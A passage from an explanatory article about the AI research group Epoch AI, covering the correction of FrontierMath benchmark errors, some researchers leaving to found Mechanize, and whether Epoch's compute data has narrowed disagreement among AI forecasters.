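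Epoch handled the correction well. It announced the errors before it knew their full extent, counted the changes and kept the old version available. However, the errors had survived for about 19 months in a benchmark that expert mathematicians had written and checked. Keeping all but twelve of the problems private stops companies from training on them, but it also stops outsiders from finding mistakes. Cotra's model had many faults, but anyone could download it and look for them. OpenAI was also involved in the repair, since Epoch AI lists a "FrontierMath Data Audit" among its work with the company in 2026.

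### Leaving to automate the economy

In April 2025 Besiroglu announced that he and two other Epoch researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, were starting Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Dyos (2025) reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* that the company described its potential market as the world's wages, about $60 trillion a year. The head of PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, called Besiroglu a traitor, and other critics said Epoch's research must have been helping AI companies all along.

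Sevilla replied that he had started Epoch to learn more about AI and its risks, and had become more sceptical of the risks as he learned. He said his colleagues held a variety of views and that this helped them work out what would happen. Epoch officially takes no side on whether AI progress is good, and acknowledges that many of its projects may speed that progress up.

Erdil and Besiroglu's decision to found Mechanize was consistent with their 2023 review, which had treated explosive growth from automation as a serious prospect. The business would profit from that growth. This doesn't make their earlier calculations wrong, but it gives readers a reason to check the ones that rest on judgement, such as their low estimate of the chance that regulation would stop the boom. Hobbhahn had instead gone into testing models for deception. Both sides had seen the same data, and neither had changed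 its mind about what to do.

### Whether the data brought forecasters together

Forecasters now argue much less about the growth of compute than they did in 2020. The later corrections to Cotra's and Davidson's models both started from Epoch's figures. Sevilla noted that two well-known forecasts of very fast progress, *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, also rely heavily on Epoch's work, though he disagrees with both forecasts.

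Forecasters' dates still differ because they disagree about what AI's inputs will produce, and Epoch's data measure only the inputs. Before leaving Epoch, Erdil and Barnett recorded a debate for it about whether AGI was three years or three decades away, although they had worked from the same databases. No survey has asked the same forecasters for their dates before and after seeing Epoch's data, so any impression that their dates have converged comes from published arguments.

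Some Epoch staff now forecast narrower questions that events will settle soon. About a year after GATE's release, an Epoch AI researcher published probabilities that AI would be able to do parts of his own job by given dates, well enough for him to use the results. The tasks included rebuilding GATE's interactive website. He gave one task even odds by mid-2028, but said he did not expect to lose his job by early 2029.
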